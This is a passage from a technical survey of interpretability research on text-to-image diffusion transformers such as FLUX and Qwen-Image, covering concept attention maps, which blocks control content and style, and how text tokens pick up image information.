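In the earlier example with the prompt "a cube", comparing attention outputs locates the cube, while the direct heat map highlighted the background. The outputs were (0.24, 0.67) for the word, (0.12, 0.87) for the cube region and (0.24, 0.09) for the background. The word's output has a dot product of 0.61 with the cube region's output and 0.12 with the background's.

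Two results support the account that, after a concept token has attended to the image, the method largely compares image content with image content. When Helbling and colleagues compared text and image values directly, before attention had mixed them, mIoU was only 29.7%. These values come from different matrices, so there is no reason for them to match. Concept tokens that couldn't attend to the image also did badly, presumably because their outputs contained only text values.

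The dot product also sums over all heads, so heads with larger values contribute more. A plain average of attention weights counts every head equally, even those whose values are too small to matter.

### Follow-ups in 2026

ConceptAttention's maps depend on which other concepts are on the list. In the three-patch example, adding "sphere" with the same output as "ball" would lower the ball patch's share for "ball" from 0.75 to 0.43, although the picture hasn't changed. (In the real method, the new token would also alter the outputs of the others.)

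*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measured this weakness in FLUX.1 [schnell] by listing all the Pascal VOC classes at once instead of only the relevant one and a few backgrounds. With the full list, ConceptAttention reached an mIoU of 64.5% on single-class pictures, compared with 76.5% in the original test.

Their remedy uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to every possible smaller team. Here the players are concepts. The method recomputes the map for "ball" with many subsets of the other concepts and averages the results, so the final map doesn't depend on any single list of concepts. It reuses stored activations and needs only one pass through FLUX.1. Averaging raised mIoU from 64.5% to 76.8% on Pascal VOC pictures with one class and from 47.6% to 55.3% on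 those with several. On the harder COCO collection, mIoU rose from 65.6% to 72.0% for pictures with one class and from 35.0% to 39.0% for those with several.

The follow-up confirms that the maps find objects well above chance, but it qualifies the original scores, which relied on a short, well-chosen list. When a COCO picture contains several objects, even the improved map overlaps rather poorly with the true outline.

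*MMDiff* (2026) uses the idea for dense prediction (producing a value for every position in an image), guided by concept tokens such as "object" and "background". *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to video generators. It produces a map for each frame, covers words for motion, and selects the features that respond to movement, so the map can locate a motion in time as well as in space.

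### What a sharp map establishes

A sharp map shows that a concept is linearly readable from particular image tokens, since a dot product is enough to pick them out. In the terms introduced earlier, the image tokens represent and localise the concept. This claim is slightly weaker than one based on an ordinary linear probe, which uses the same direction for every picture. ConceptAttention computes a new direction from each picture it segments, so a good score doesn't prove that FLUX.1 has one fixed direction for "cube".

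The map also doesn't show that the model uses the information at that position. By design, concept tokens have no effect on the picture. The segmentation tests used photographs, so no word in a prompt had caused the objects to appear, and the maps worked because FLUX.1 could recognise what was already there.

This limits what the maps can show about attribute binding. If FLUX.1 mistakenly generates a blue cube and a red ball, an accurate map for "red" will highlight the ball. The map shows where red appears in the image, whether or not it is on the right object, but not how it came to be there.

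Finding out how a concept reached a region of the image requires intervening on the model, such as by attention knockout or ablation. For example, *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) reports that suppressing a small fraction of the attention heads in FLUX.1 [dev] removed the target concept from the image.

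## Which blocks determine content and which determine style

FLUX.1's image tokens can attend to the prompt in all 57 blocks, but some blocks may determine the object and others its colour or painting style. Someone who knew which blocks did what could restyle a picture without changing its subject, or retrain a handful of blocks to remove one character. Earlier studies had traced artistic styles and other visual concepts in U-Nets to a small number of layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar patterns in the transformers FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA. Only FLUX is a multimodal diffusion transformer. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and SANA has 10 by the paper's count, and both use cross-attention, so their text tokens never attend to the image.

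### Scoring a block by what words add to the image

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, so Zarei and colleagues measure the vector that a word adds to an image token. For image token i and text token j,

contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · W_out,ₕ ‖

Here Aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight in head h, vₕ(j) is the text token's value in that head, and W_out,ₕ is the head's slice of the output matrix. The sum runs over all heads, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

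Suppose an image token gives "Batman" a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads. If the word's values, after the output matrix, are (4, 0) and (0, 3), the word adds (2, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (2, 1.5), a vector of length 2.5. If the values are instead (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the two heads cancel and the word adds 0, even though the attention weights are the same.

The method averages the contributions over all image tokens, prompts and random seeds, which gives each block one score for the words that name the target. The K blocks with the highest scores are the candidates for where the model stores its knowledge of the target.

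In FLUX, the score leaves out the gate on the attention output, so a block with a high score would hardly change the image if its gate were near zero. The score also counts only the tokens that name the target. T5 may have spread some information about Batman to neighbouring words, and the score doesn't count whatever the image tokens take from those words.

### Withholding the knowledge from the top blocks

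Zarei and colleagues built a set of prompts called LOCK, with 1,279 targets in six categories. Each prompt has a neutral version that replaces the target with a general term. For example, "The Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert".

| Category | Example | Targets | Prompts per target (ranking / testing) | Neutral term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic style | Van Gogh | 1,108 | 20 / 30 | a painting |
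| Copyrighted characters | Batman | 31 | 20 / 30 | a character |
| Unsafe content | a naked woman | 50 | 10 / 20 | a person |
| Celebrities | Albert Einstein | 30 | 20 / 25 | a person |
| Landmarks | the Eiffel Tower | 20 | 10 / 20 | a place |
| Animals | a black panther | 40 | 20 / 30 | an animal |

To test a ranking, the researchers generate a picture from the original prompt but feed the neutral prompt to the top K blocks. If Batman disappears, those blocks were necessary for generating him. They use LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the target is in the picture. They also use CLIP, and for styles they use CSD, a network that compares artistic styles.

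In PixArt-α, every block reads the same text encoder output, so changing the text in block 10 doesn't affect what block 11 reads. In FLUX, block 10 passes its updated text tokens to block 11. Zarei and colleagues therefore run FLUX once with the original prompt and once with a neutral one, and overwrite the text tokens entering the chosen blocks with those from the neutral run. The paper doesn't specify which text tokens the block after a chosen block receives. If it receives the overwritten ones, Batman is missing from the text tokens in all later blocks too, and a single early block could appear to hold all the model's information about him. The test isolates the chosen blocks only if the original text tokens are restored after them.

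### How concentrated each kind of knowledge is

SANA's high-scoring blocks formed a narrow group. PixArt-α's were more scattered, although some ranked high for most targets. The maps compared here mark the top 40% of blocks, or about 23 of FLUX's 57, so they show broad regions of the network.

In FLUX, withholding the target from the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than it removed animals. For copyrighted characters, withholding it from just two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score, but this was not consistent in the other models. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX spreads its knowledge of animals over more blocks. They don't describe unsafe content as especially concentrated or spread out.

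Another explanation for the difference is that some targets need more correct details to be recognized. A face has to be right in many details to be recognizable as Albert Einstein, while a giraffe is still recognizable if its head is slightly wrong. If withholding the name from ten blocks removed 30% of the relevant detail in both cases, LLaVA would probably still recognize the giraffe but not Einstein, even with knowledge of the two spread equally widely across the blocks.

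The number of blocks involved in an artistic style varied a lot between artists. In PixArt-α, intervening in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by the number of blocks and gave the groups to GPT-4o. According to its output, abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to find a pattern in lists of painters will usually produce one.

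They also compared their ranking with a brute-force search of all 28 windows of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered the CSD score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking achieved 86% of the best window's reduction with about a 28th of the computation. The comparison doesn't show how well six random blocks would have done.

In practical tests, also on PixArt-α, retraining only five of the 28 blocks to forget an artist worked about as well as retraining all of them, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. It also preserved other styles better. This could be because the five blocks were well chosen, or because changing fewer weights tends to do less damage whichever blocks are retrained. Retraining five low-ranked blocks would help distinguish between these explanations.

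### The prompt swap in SplitFlux

*SplitFlux* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar intervention to test what different parts of FLUX determine. The method uses three runs. The first two use prompts P₁ and P₂, and supply their text tokens at each block to the third. The third run starts as a copy of the P₁ run but receives the P₂ run's text tokens in a chosen range of blocks.

The "content" prompts named different objects, in the form "a photo of a {object}". The "style" prompts differed only in a colour word, so the experiment did not directly test brushwork or artistic style. Each set had ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds, for 100 pictures. An object detector checked the content, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, checked the colour. The percentages show how often P₂ determined the result. Blocks are numbered from 1 here, so 1–19 are the double-stream blocks.

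| Blocks that received P₂ | P₂'s object appeared | P₂'s colour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the single-stream blocks are critical for generating the image, and that the early ones control content while the later ones control style.

The paper does not state explicitly which prompt the third run uses outside the chosen range, but the results imply that the text tokens must have returned to P₁ at block 20. If P₂'s text tokens had continued from block 19 into block 20, all the single-stream blocks would have received P₂, as in the second row, and P₂'s object should have appeared, but it never did.

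### Two readings of the zero

The first row could mean that the double-stream blocks prepare the text but put hardly any information about the object into the image tokens, which pick it up later. It could also mean that the double-stream blocks write P₂'s object into the image tokens, but blocks 20–57 then read P₁ and overwrite that object with P₁'s.

A simple model shows why the table can't distinguish between these interpretations. Suppose each group of blocks pushes the image towards the object in the text it receives, with a fixed strength, and the object with the larger total appears. The example below compares two sets of strengths for blocks 1–19, 20–29 and 30–57. Pushes towards P₂'s object count as positive and the others as negative, so P₂'s object appears when the sum is positive.

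| Blocks that received P₂ | Strengths 0, 10, 1 | Strengths 3, 10, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0 − 10 − 1 = −11 | 3 − 10 − 1 = −8 |
| 20–57 | 0 + 10 + 1 = 11 | −3 + 10 + 1 = 8 |
| 20–29 | 0 + 10 − 1 = 9 | −3 + 10 − 1 = 6 |
| 30–57 | 0 − 10 + 1 = −9 | −3 − 10 + 1 = −12 |

The signs agree in every row, so both networks would produce SplitFlux's content column. In the second network, the double-stream blocks supply 3 of the 14 units. In this model, the column implies only that blocks 20–29 outweigh all the others combined, which is still striking for ten of 57 blocks.

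The colour column is much weaker evidence for a special group of blocks, because an almost even spread of influence over the whole network would produce the same pattern. The "style" range contains 28 blocks and the "content" range only ten. Suppose each double-stream block pushes towards its colour with a strength of 1 and each single-stream block with 1.1. Blocks 30–57 would then outweigh all the others, 30.8 to 30, while blocks 20–29 would total only 11 and be outweighed.

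The voting model is a simplification, because each block in a real transformer responds to the outputs of earlier blocks. But it shows that a block with a success rate of 0% can still contribute.

The swap also preserves much of the double-stream blocks' processing. P₂'s text tokens at block 20 have already passed through 19 blocks in their own run, where they could attend to a half-finished picture of P₂'s object. When they determine the content of the third run, they may carry information that the double-stream blocks computed. The first row therefore measures only what image tokens take from the text in those blocks, not how useful the blocks are for processing the text. The zero doesn't conflict with Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov's finding that suppressing text features in double-stream blocks can remove a cat, because those changes stay in the text tokens and reach the single-stream blocks.

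### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would give the single-stream blocks text that favours neither object. Blocks 1–19 would receive the text tokens of "a photo of a cat", and blocks 20–57 would receive those of "a photo of an object" from a separate run. CLIP's pooled vector would also have to come from the neutral prompt, because it modulates every block. If cats appeared more often than when every block received the neutral prompt, the double-stream blocks must have added information about cats to the image tokens. If cats did not appear more often, the result would strongly support the first reading.

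A finer version of this experiment would work within the first denoising step. A cat run and a dog run would start from the same noise and use the same pooled vector, so any difference between their image tokens after block 19 would have to come from what the double-stream blocks read from the text tokens. The experiment would then copy the cat run's image tokens into the dog run at that point, keep the dog run's text tokens, and measure how far the predicted velocity moves towards the cat run's. Because this measures a share of the difference, it could detect a contribution too small to change the object in the finished image.

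The evidence on early blocks comes from a different task. *TReFT* (2025) alters a photograph in one step, for example by turning a horse into a zebra. The activations changed only slightly over the first 30 blocks of its MM-DiT, and the zebra began to emerge in the last eight. *TReFT* removes the text branch from the early blocks to save time, on the hypothesis that these blocks mainly extract features from the input picture. That favours the first reading, but a network that starts from a photograph has less need for text in its early blocks than one that starts from noise.

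### A blurred boundary at block 30

Yang and colleagues also tested their division of the blocks by training. They used LoRA, which learns small additions to a model's weight matrices, to capture the subject of a single picture in some single-stream blocks and its style in others. When they loaded only the additions from the content blocks, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Also loading those from blocks 30, 31 and 32 preserved more of the subject but brought in more of the style.

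They therefore trained blocks 30 and 31 with a more restricted addition. Leaving these two blocks untrained lowered the subject's similarity to the original from 0.784 to 0.709 and the style's from 0.370 to 0.337. Subject and style both depend somewhat on these blocks, so the change from content to style around block 30 looks gradual. Training experiments show where the network can learn a style, which may not be where it normally produces one.

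### Skipping one block at a time

Skipping a block is a cruder intervention than changing its text. Since each block adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can skip it by passing the tokens on unchanged. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this for every block of FLUX with 64 prompts. They compared the pictures with the originals using DINOv2, and defined a block's vitality as

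vitality = 1 − average similarity

In the paper's numbering, which starts at 0, skipping block 0 left only noise. Skipping block 18, the last double-stream block, changed the overall structure and the identity of the subjects. Skipping block 56, the last block in the network, altered texture and fine detail. Skipping block 5 or 52 made little difference. The vital blocks were spread over the whole network.

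*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, and added Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. Skipping the first few blocks or the late ones did the most damage, while most of the middle ones mattered less. Block 18 stood out again in FLUX, as did block 35 of 38 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Block 18 is vital in both skipping studies, yet SplitFlux changed the prompt in every double-stream block, including this one, without changing the object. These results are compatible because block 18 still did its normal processing in SplitFlux, only with different words. Skipping it sends the single-stream blocks tokens in a form they never received in training, which could spoil the picture even if block 18 had no part in choosing the object.

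### Silencing the text in one block

Li and colleagues also replaced the text tokens with zeros, one block at a time. This usually did more harm than skipping the whole block, especially in blocks 0–20, and in FLUX the damage was larger in the double-stream part. Qwen-Image was more robust, and its first and last few blocks mattered most.

This seems to contradict SplitFlux's 0%. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the original text tokens are restored after the silenced block, which the description doesn't say. If they aren't, zeroing them at block 5 also removes the prompt from every later block. Early blocks would then seem more important simply because more blocks follow them, and SplitFlux would predict the same damage.

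If the text does return, the double-stream blocks need it for something, though not necessarily for choosing the object. Zeros are also an unnatural input. Normalisation leaves them at zero and modulation adds the same shift to each, so in FLUX all text tokens end up with identical keys and values. They still receive attention but carry no information that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

In a third test, Li and colleagues doubled the text token vectors in one block at a time, which improved results for some blocks. Their final method strengthens the text in selected blocks and raises Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score from 66.42% to 71.63%. They attribute the gain to stronger interaction between text and image in those blocks. But if the doubling is applied in the residual stream, normalisation cancels it within that block. The benefit would then have to come from later blocks, whose additions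 change the doubled text vectors less.

In all these tests, the curves for colour, shape and spatial relations had similar forms across the blocks, so the same blocks mattered for all three. SplitFlux, however, found different ranges of blocks for objects and colours. Silencing the text in a single block may be too crude to reveal a division between content and style, or the division may partly reflect the unequal ranges in SplitFlux.

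### Whether the rankings agree

The two skipping studies agree fairly well on FLUX, as expected, since they use the same intervention and share a similarity measure. Other interventions give different rankings. *FreeFlux* removed or shifted the position codes of the image keys in one block at a time, using 50 prompts with five seeds each. The image changed most at block 2 and least at block 0, and the effect had no simple relation to depth. Block 0 is indispensable as a whole, but its attention hardly depends on position.

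| Change to FLUX | Blocks with the largest effect, counted from 0 |
|---|---|
| Skipping a block (Avrahami and colleagues) | Vital blocks include 0, 18 and 56 |
| Skipping a block (Li and colleagues) | 0–5, 18 and late blocks |
| Disturbing position codes (*FreeFlux*) | 2 |
| Swapping the object in the text (Yang and colleagues) | 19–28 |
| Swapping the colour in the text (Yang and colleagues) | 29–56 |

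Testing blocks one by one also ignores how they work together. *Inject Where It Matters* (Goncharova, Ivanova and Alanov, 2026) makes this objection to *Stable Flow* and searches for whole sets of blocks instead. It does this for image editing, where the model copies image features from a run that reproduces the source picture into a run with a new prompt. Copying features in more blocks preserves more of the source picture but can suppress the edit.

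There are about nine billion ways to choose nine of FLUX's 57 blocks, so they used reinforcement learning. A program proposed sets, tried each on real edits and learned from a reward:

reward = α · CLIP score − LPIPS

LPIPS measures the visible difference from the source picture, and α sets the weight given to the new prompt. When only LPIPS counted, the program tended to select early and final double-stream blocks together with late single-stream blocks. When only the CLIP score counted, its sets of three and six contained only middle and late single-stream blocks. The LPIPS-only and CLIP-only sets shared no blocks, whether the program chose three, six or nine. The CLIP-only sets probably contain the blocks where copying interferes least with the new prompt, which aren't necessarily those that use the prompt most.

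The same study compared *Stable Flow*'s nine vital blocks with three random sets of nine on 140 edits. The vital blocks preserved the source image better (an LPIPS of 0.429 against an average of 0.471) but matched the new prompt less well (a CLIP score of 26.09 against 26.46). Skipping blocks therefore does find ones that matter for keeping an image intact, but an editor might also want a closer match to the prompt.

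On 60 validation edits, the set of blocks that Goncharova and colleagues learned with a mixture of both objectives had a lower LPIPS than all 50 random sets they tried. But its reward was hardly above the random average (3.581 against 3.578), and 20 of the random sets scored higher. Many different sets of blocks seem to work about equally well for editing. The learned preferences are provisional, because each combination of objective and set size had only one training run.

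Block numbers transfer even less well between models. Block 18 is the last double-stream block in FLUX, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has separate weights for text and image tokens throughout, and its sensitive block 35 is near the end. Shin and colleagues found that the blocks with the best attention maps also differed between models. FLUX's block 18 came first in their smoothed ranking, so it maps objects accurately. Skipping it does great damage to the image, but changing the words it receives doesn't change which object appears.

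## What text tokens pick up from the image, and what they pass on

When a user supplies only a prompt, the prompt and the picture describe the same things, so it is hard to show that text tokens hold information from the picture. This is easier to show in image editing. If the instruction is "draw a chair in this color" and the color green appears only in the reference picture, any information about green in the text tokens must have come from that picture.

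Ge and colleagues built 2,875 editing tasks on this principle for FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, the 32-block version. The instructions never named the property being studied.

| Task | Number | Reference picture | Property under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an object | 789 | Indoor or outdoor scene | Setting |
| Remove an object | 726 | Indoor or outdoor scene | Setting |
| Place a subject in a new situation | 900 | Drawing, or photograph of a similar subject | Style |
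| Draw an object in "this color" | 320 | One of eight plain colours | Colour |
| Place a person in a new situation | 140 | One of ten real people | Identity |

The style tasks are demanding because the instruction asks for "a photograph". If the result looks like a cartoon, the reference's style has overridden the instruction's wording.

### Decoding the text tokens

For every task, the researchers used the method from the colour test described earlier, feeding the text tokens of one edit into a new generation that had no prompt or reference picture. For most tasks, they saved the tokens after the eighth and last double-stream block and inserted them before the first block of the new run, at all four denoising steps.

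The colour tasks needed a different procedure, because tokens inserted before the first block gave the picture only a faint tint. The researchers saved the tokens after the 10th single-stream block, inserted them at the same depth in the new run and generated the picture in one step. Image quality dropped, but the colour became obvious.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared the new pictures with the references:

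| Property | Found in the decoded picture |
|---|---|
| Colour | 100.0% |
| Style | 91.8% |
| Setting, when adding an object | 76.8% |
| Setting, when removing an object | 69.0% |
| Person's identity | 0.0% |

For example, the instruction to add a traffic cone didn't mention a parking garage, but the decoded picture showed a cone in one. The tokens also retained general traits of people. One reference showed an Asian man, and the decoded picture showed a different Asian man.

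The rates for colour and setting aren't directly comparable, because the procedures differed and the colour question was narrow, while a scene passed if the judge could point to any colour, texture, shape or layout that came from the reference. The 0% for identity could mean either that the text tokens contain no information about a particular face, or that they contain it in a form that the first block can't use as text.

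### Blocking and copying

Ge and colleagues also blocked attention to the reference picture in every block, for colour, style and identity. The table gives the share of edits that lost the property:

| Tokens that could not attend to the reference | Colour lost | Style lost | Identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Padding tokens only | 70.0% | 62.9% | 16.7% |
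| Instruction tokens only | 5.0% | 27.6% | 7.8% |
| Image tokens | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |

Style therefore depends mainly on the route through the text tokens, as colour does, while a person's identity depends mainly on the direct route from reference tokens to image tokens. The paper claims that identity skips the text tokens entirely, but blocking the text route changed the person in 45.6% of the tests. Perhaps the text tokens carry traits such as age, and changing these is enough to make someone look like a different person. In one example, a girl became younger. The percentages for people correspond to only 90 tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the 45.6% figure is about 36% to 56%.

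The test that copied text tokens between edits with different references also covered style and separate parts of the text list. This table gives the share of results that took on the property of the source edit's reference:

| Text tokens copied | Colour | Style | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Padding only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

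The two edits always started from different noise, so shared noise can't explain the transfer. The copied tokens were inserted at the depth they came from, where the later blocks normally use them. This makes it less likely that the text tokens contain a face that the decoding experiment simply failed to detect.

A further test removed the reference partway through the network. Up to a chosen block, text tokens could attend to the reference but image tokens could not. After that block, neither could. In the published examples, a cartoon style survived only if the cutoff came after the eighth double-stream block, and a green chair stayed green only if it came after the 10th single-stream block. By those blocks, the text tokens evidently held enough information to supply the style or colour without the reference. The paper gives example images but no success rate, so it is less certain that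 the same blocks mark the boundary in every edit.

The colour becomes available in the text tokens at block 18 of 32, leaving 14 blocks for image tokens to take it up. In FLUX.1, *SplitFlux* found that the later single-stream blocks determined colour. Both results are consistent with image tokens in both models taking colour from the text late in the network.

### How far to trust the judge

All these percentages rely on yes-or-no answers from Claude Opus 4.7, which also wrote most of the editing instructions. In the experiments with instruction tokens, Claude reported a transferred colour in only 0.4% of tests, so it didn't simply tend to say yes.

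The wording of the questions also affects the results. When the text route was blocked, the judge was asked whether the property had been lost, but when the direct route was blocked, it was asked whether the property was still there. Because the judge had to answer "no" if it couldn't tell, unclear pictures counted as "kept" in the first case and "lost" in the second. This works against the paper's conclusion for colour and style, which makes the large differences there more convincing, but it favours the conclusion for identity and may exaggerate the importance of the direct route.

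### Why padding tokens?

Copying only the padding tokens transferred colour and style almost as well as copying all the text tokens. When Ge and colleagues decoded the padding tokens alone, the picture showed the reference's setting but sometimes lacked the object the instruction had asked for. Decoding only the instruction tokens produced the object without the setting.

Padding tokens might be free to hold other information because they don't stand for a word. They also usually far outnumber the instruction tokens, so the padding experiment changes many more tokens than the instruction experiment. Copying equal numbers of each kind would show whether a single padding token holds more of the reference than a single instruction token.

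Ge and colleagues suggest that the maximum text length limits how much information about the reference the text tokens can hold, but they didn't test this by varying the length. If they are right, lowering the maximum to save computation might make colour and style transfer worse.

*Padding Tone* (2025) had already found visual information in the padding tokens of a FLUX model that generated images from prompts alone. The study kept the padding tokens during generation and replaced all the others with clean padding. For "two dogs writing poetry", the picture retained several visual features but not the writing. Most of the prompt's meaning stayed in the word tokens. The padding in that model seems to hold supplementary detail, whereas in FLUX.2 editing it holds properties that the instruction never mentions.

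### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's text input ends with five tokens from the chat template: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that these tokens receive much of the attention that image tokens give to text, even though they describe nothing in the picture.

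| Prompts | Average number of prompt tokens | Share of image-to-text attention on the template | Attention per template token relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | about 92% | 4.6 times |
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese prompts) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |

On GenEval, the template received 19% of the image tokens' total attention and the prompt 4.6%. The rest went to other image tokens.

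The template comes after the prompt, so the text encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in it. To test this, the researchers averaged the template tokens from 100 prompts and used the average to replace the template tokens of 40 other prompts. The resulting pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so the template tokens contain little information specific to the prompt when they enter the transformer. In a few cases the average changed the object, sometimes into a human portrait, which is also what the model generates from an empty prompt. Stronger guidance largely corrected these failures.

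The researchers then tested whether the template tokens acquire information inside the transformer, using a distilled version of Qwen-Image run for a single step. The model still generated an apple when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt, but the apple disappeared when they could not attend to the image tokens in the first two blocks. Preventing attention to the image tokens in the first block alone had little effect.

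They infer that information about the object travels indirectly. In the first block, image tokens get it from the prompt, and in the second, template tokens get it from the image tokens. In later blocks, image tokens attend to the template tokens, which keeps the object in place.

#### Apples and bananas

To see which attention heads carry the object, the researchers copied queries, keys and values from a run with the prompt "A banana" into a run with "An apple", one head after another. A banana appeared after they had replaced about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt. When they started with the heads that attended most to it, the picture drifted towards the default portrait.

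The paper takes this as a sign that the object is stored in the template tokens. But copying each head also copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so the banana could have come from the image tokens.

A separate test in the paper's appendix supports that possibility. Copying only the template tokens' queries, keys and values soon ruined the apple, but the picture moved towards the default portrait and never became a banana, even when the copying covered all the blocks. Copying only the prompt tokens' queries, keys and values changed little until it covered nearly all the blocks. The study therefore concludes that prompt tokens, and especially image tokens, also carry part of the object's identity.

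The template tokens seem necessary for keeping the apple, but they don't determine by themselves which object appears. They might store only part of the object's identity. Alternatively, the image tokens may depend on template tokens that match the rest of the run, so any mismatch does damage. Copying template tokens between two apple runs that started from different noise could distinguish these explanations. If the apple survived, the damage in the original test would have come from the banana content.

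A head's effect also depends on its depth. Of the 270 heads that did most to turn the apple into a banana, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten and only 96 in the forty between. Copying only the early heads changed the fruit cleanly, copying the middle ones had almost no effect, and copying the late ones changed it with some distortion. The image tokens hardly attend to the template in the first block, and this attention peaks around block 20. The object is therefore largely settled before the template receives most of its attention, so the template probably does more to maintain the object than to choose it.

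#### Removing heads that attend to the prompt

If image tokens no longer need the prompt itself, some of the heads that attend to it should be dispensable. The researchers removed the heads with the most attention to prompt tokens during the last 80% of the denoising steps:

| Heads removed | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 (predicted human preference) | Attention computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 9.56 | 0% |
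| 216 | 75.8% | 9.47 | 12% |
| 288 | 75.5% | 9.29 | 16% |
| 360 | 74.7% | 8.76 | 20% |

Removing a quarter of all heads lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, although picture quality declined more noticeably. With 288 heads removed, accuracy was 75.5% when those heads were the ones attending most to the prompt, 69.6% when they were the ones attending most to the template, and 51.3% when they were chosen at random.

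Heads that attend to the template therefore matter more than heads that attend to the prompt. Removing heads at random did far more damage than removing either kind, probably because it also removed heads that pass information between image tokens. Removing even a few of those broke the picture into incoherent patches. The result applies only to later steps, when the object already exists and the computation depends more on the image than on the text, so the network may still need heads that attend to the prompt in earlier steps.

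### Rare combinations

Text tokens may also lose some of their original information. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) reports that information about individual words becomes harder to recover in deeper blocks, and calls this "prompt forgetting". The training loss depends only on the image prediction, so it doesn't directly reward the network for preserving the words. To counter the forgetting, the paper proposes feeding text features from early blocks back into later ones.

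Some prompts fail even though the model knows all the words. It may draw a child riding a swing but struggle with "a carrot riding a swing". Kang and colleagues suspected that the text tokens already contain such rare meanings but are too similar to one another for the image generator to use them. They therefore moved each token away from the average of the prompt's tokens. Leaving out a normalising factor, the rule is

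ê = ē + σ · (e − ē)

where e is a text token, ē is the average and σ is the scaling factor. Suppose two tokens are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (3, 0). With σ = 1.3 they become (3, 1.3) and (3, −1.3), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.68. Unlike a mere lengthening of the vectors, this change of direction survives normalisation.

Scaling didn't always help. To find out why, Kang and colleagues measured whether it moved the text tokens towards a "semantic" direction, which they obtained by subtracting an empty prompt's tokens from the actual prompt's. In one test, it did so for about 75% of 500 random seeds. Across 50 prompts with 100 seeds each, the average CLIP score was 0.45 when alignment with this direction improved and 0.16 when it got worse.

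The seed changes only the initial noise, so the text tokens start out the same for every seed. If scaling affects the text tokens differently with different seeds, they must have picked up something from the image.

The full method, ToRA, adjusts the text tokens before every block. It finds the directions in which the tokens vary most and multiplies the variation along them by 1.3. Then it rotates the remaining directions towards the semantic direction. ToRA needs no training, but generating a picture with Stable Diffusion 3 took 44.7 seconds instead of 21.3.

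GPT-4o and 23 people scored pictures for RareBench, a set of prompts with unusual combinations. For objects with an unusual property, Stable Diffusion 3's average score rose from 49.4 to 89.8 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the scoring, and from 33.3 to 85.2 when people did. The gains were smaller for relations between objects, where GPT-4o's average rose from 51.2 to 60.5 and the human average from 45.2 to 61.7.

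On ordinary GenEval prompts, keeping word tokens apart raised Stable Diffusion 3's score for attaching colours to the right objects (attribute binding) from 0.36 to 0.61, but raised its score for the colour of a single object only from 0.67 to 0.70. This fits the idea that the method mainly helps when the model might mix the tokens up. FLUX.1 [dev] gained less on attribute binding (0.45 to 0.51), and its single-object colour score fell from 0.79 to 0.70, although the paper says the method improves every category.

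The correction uses only the text tokens and the tokens of an empty prompt, so the rare meaning must have been available in the text tokens in some form. But the experiment doesn't show whether any text token represented a carrot on a swing. The text tokens may have contained only "carrot", "riding" and "swing", with the combination arising later in the image tokens.

### Omitted objects

Baek and colleagues found that when FLUX.1 [dev] leaves out an object, probes on the object's word can detect the failure. They balanced the data so that each object was present as often as it was absent. Recognising objects that FLUX.1 often omits would therefore not have helped the probes.

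They also compared the probes with the picture that the model was heading towards at each step, which they estimated as

x̂₀ = zₜ − t · v

For "a photo of a car and a book", the book began to appear in this estimate at the fourth step and the car at the fifth. The probes' estimates that each object was present began to rise at those same steps. Early in generation, the probes indicated that nearly every object was missing, including those that appeared later. The signal therefore seems to track what is in the unfinished picture rather than predict that an object will fail to appear.

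In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the probes worked on T5's tokens but did poorly on CLIP's. A model can evidently store information about the image in some text tokens and not in others, even when all of them can attend to the image.

The correction strengthens the "missing" signal in the keys of the object's word during the first 15 of 30 steps. Baek and colleagues compared it with several controls on FLUX.1:

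| Direction added to the keys | Heads | Score with two objects | Score with six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Missing | Best 300 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Opposite | Best 300 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Random | Best 300 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Missing | Worst 300 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Missing | All 1,368 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

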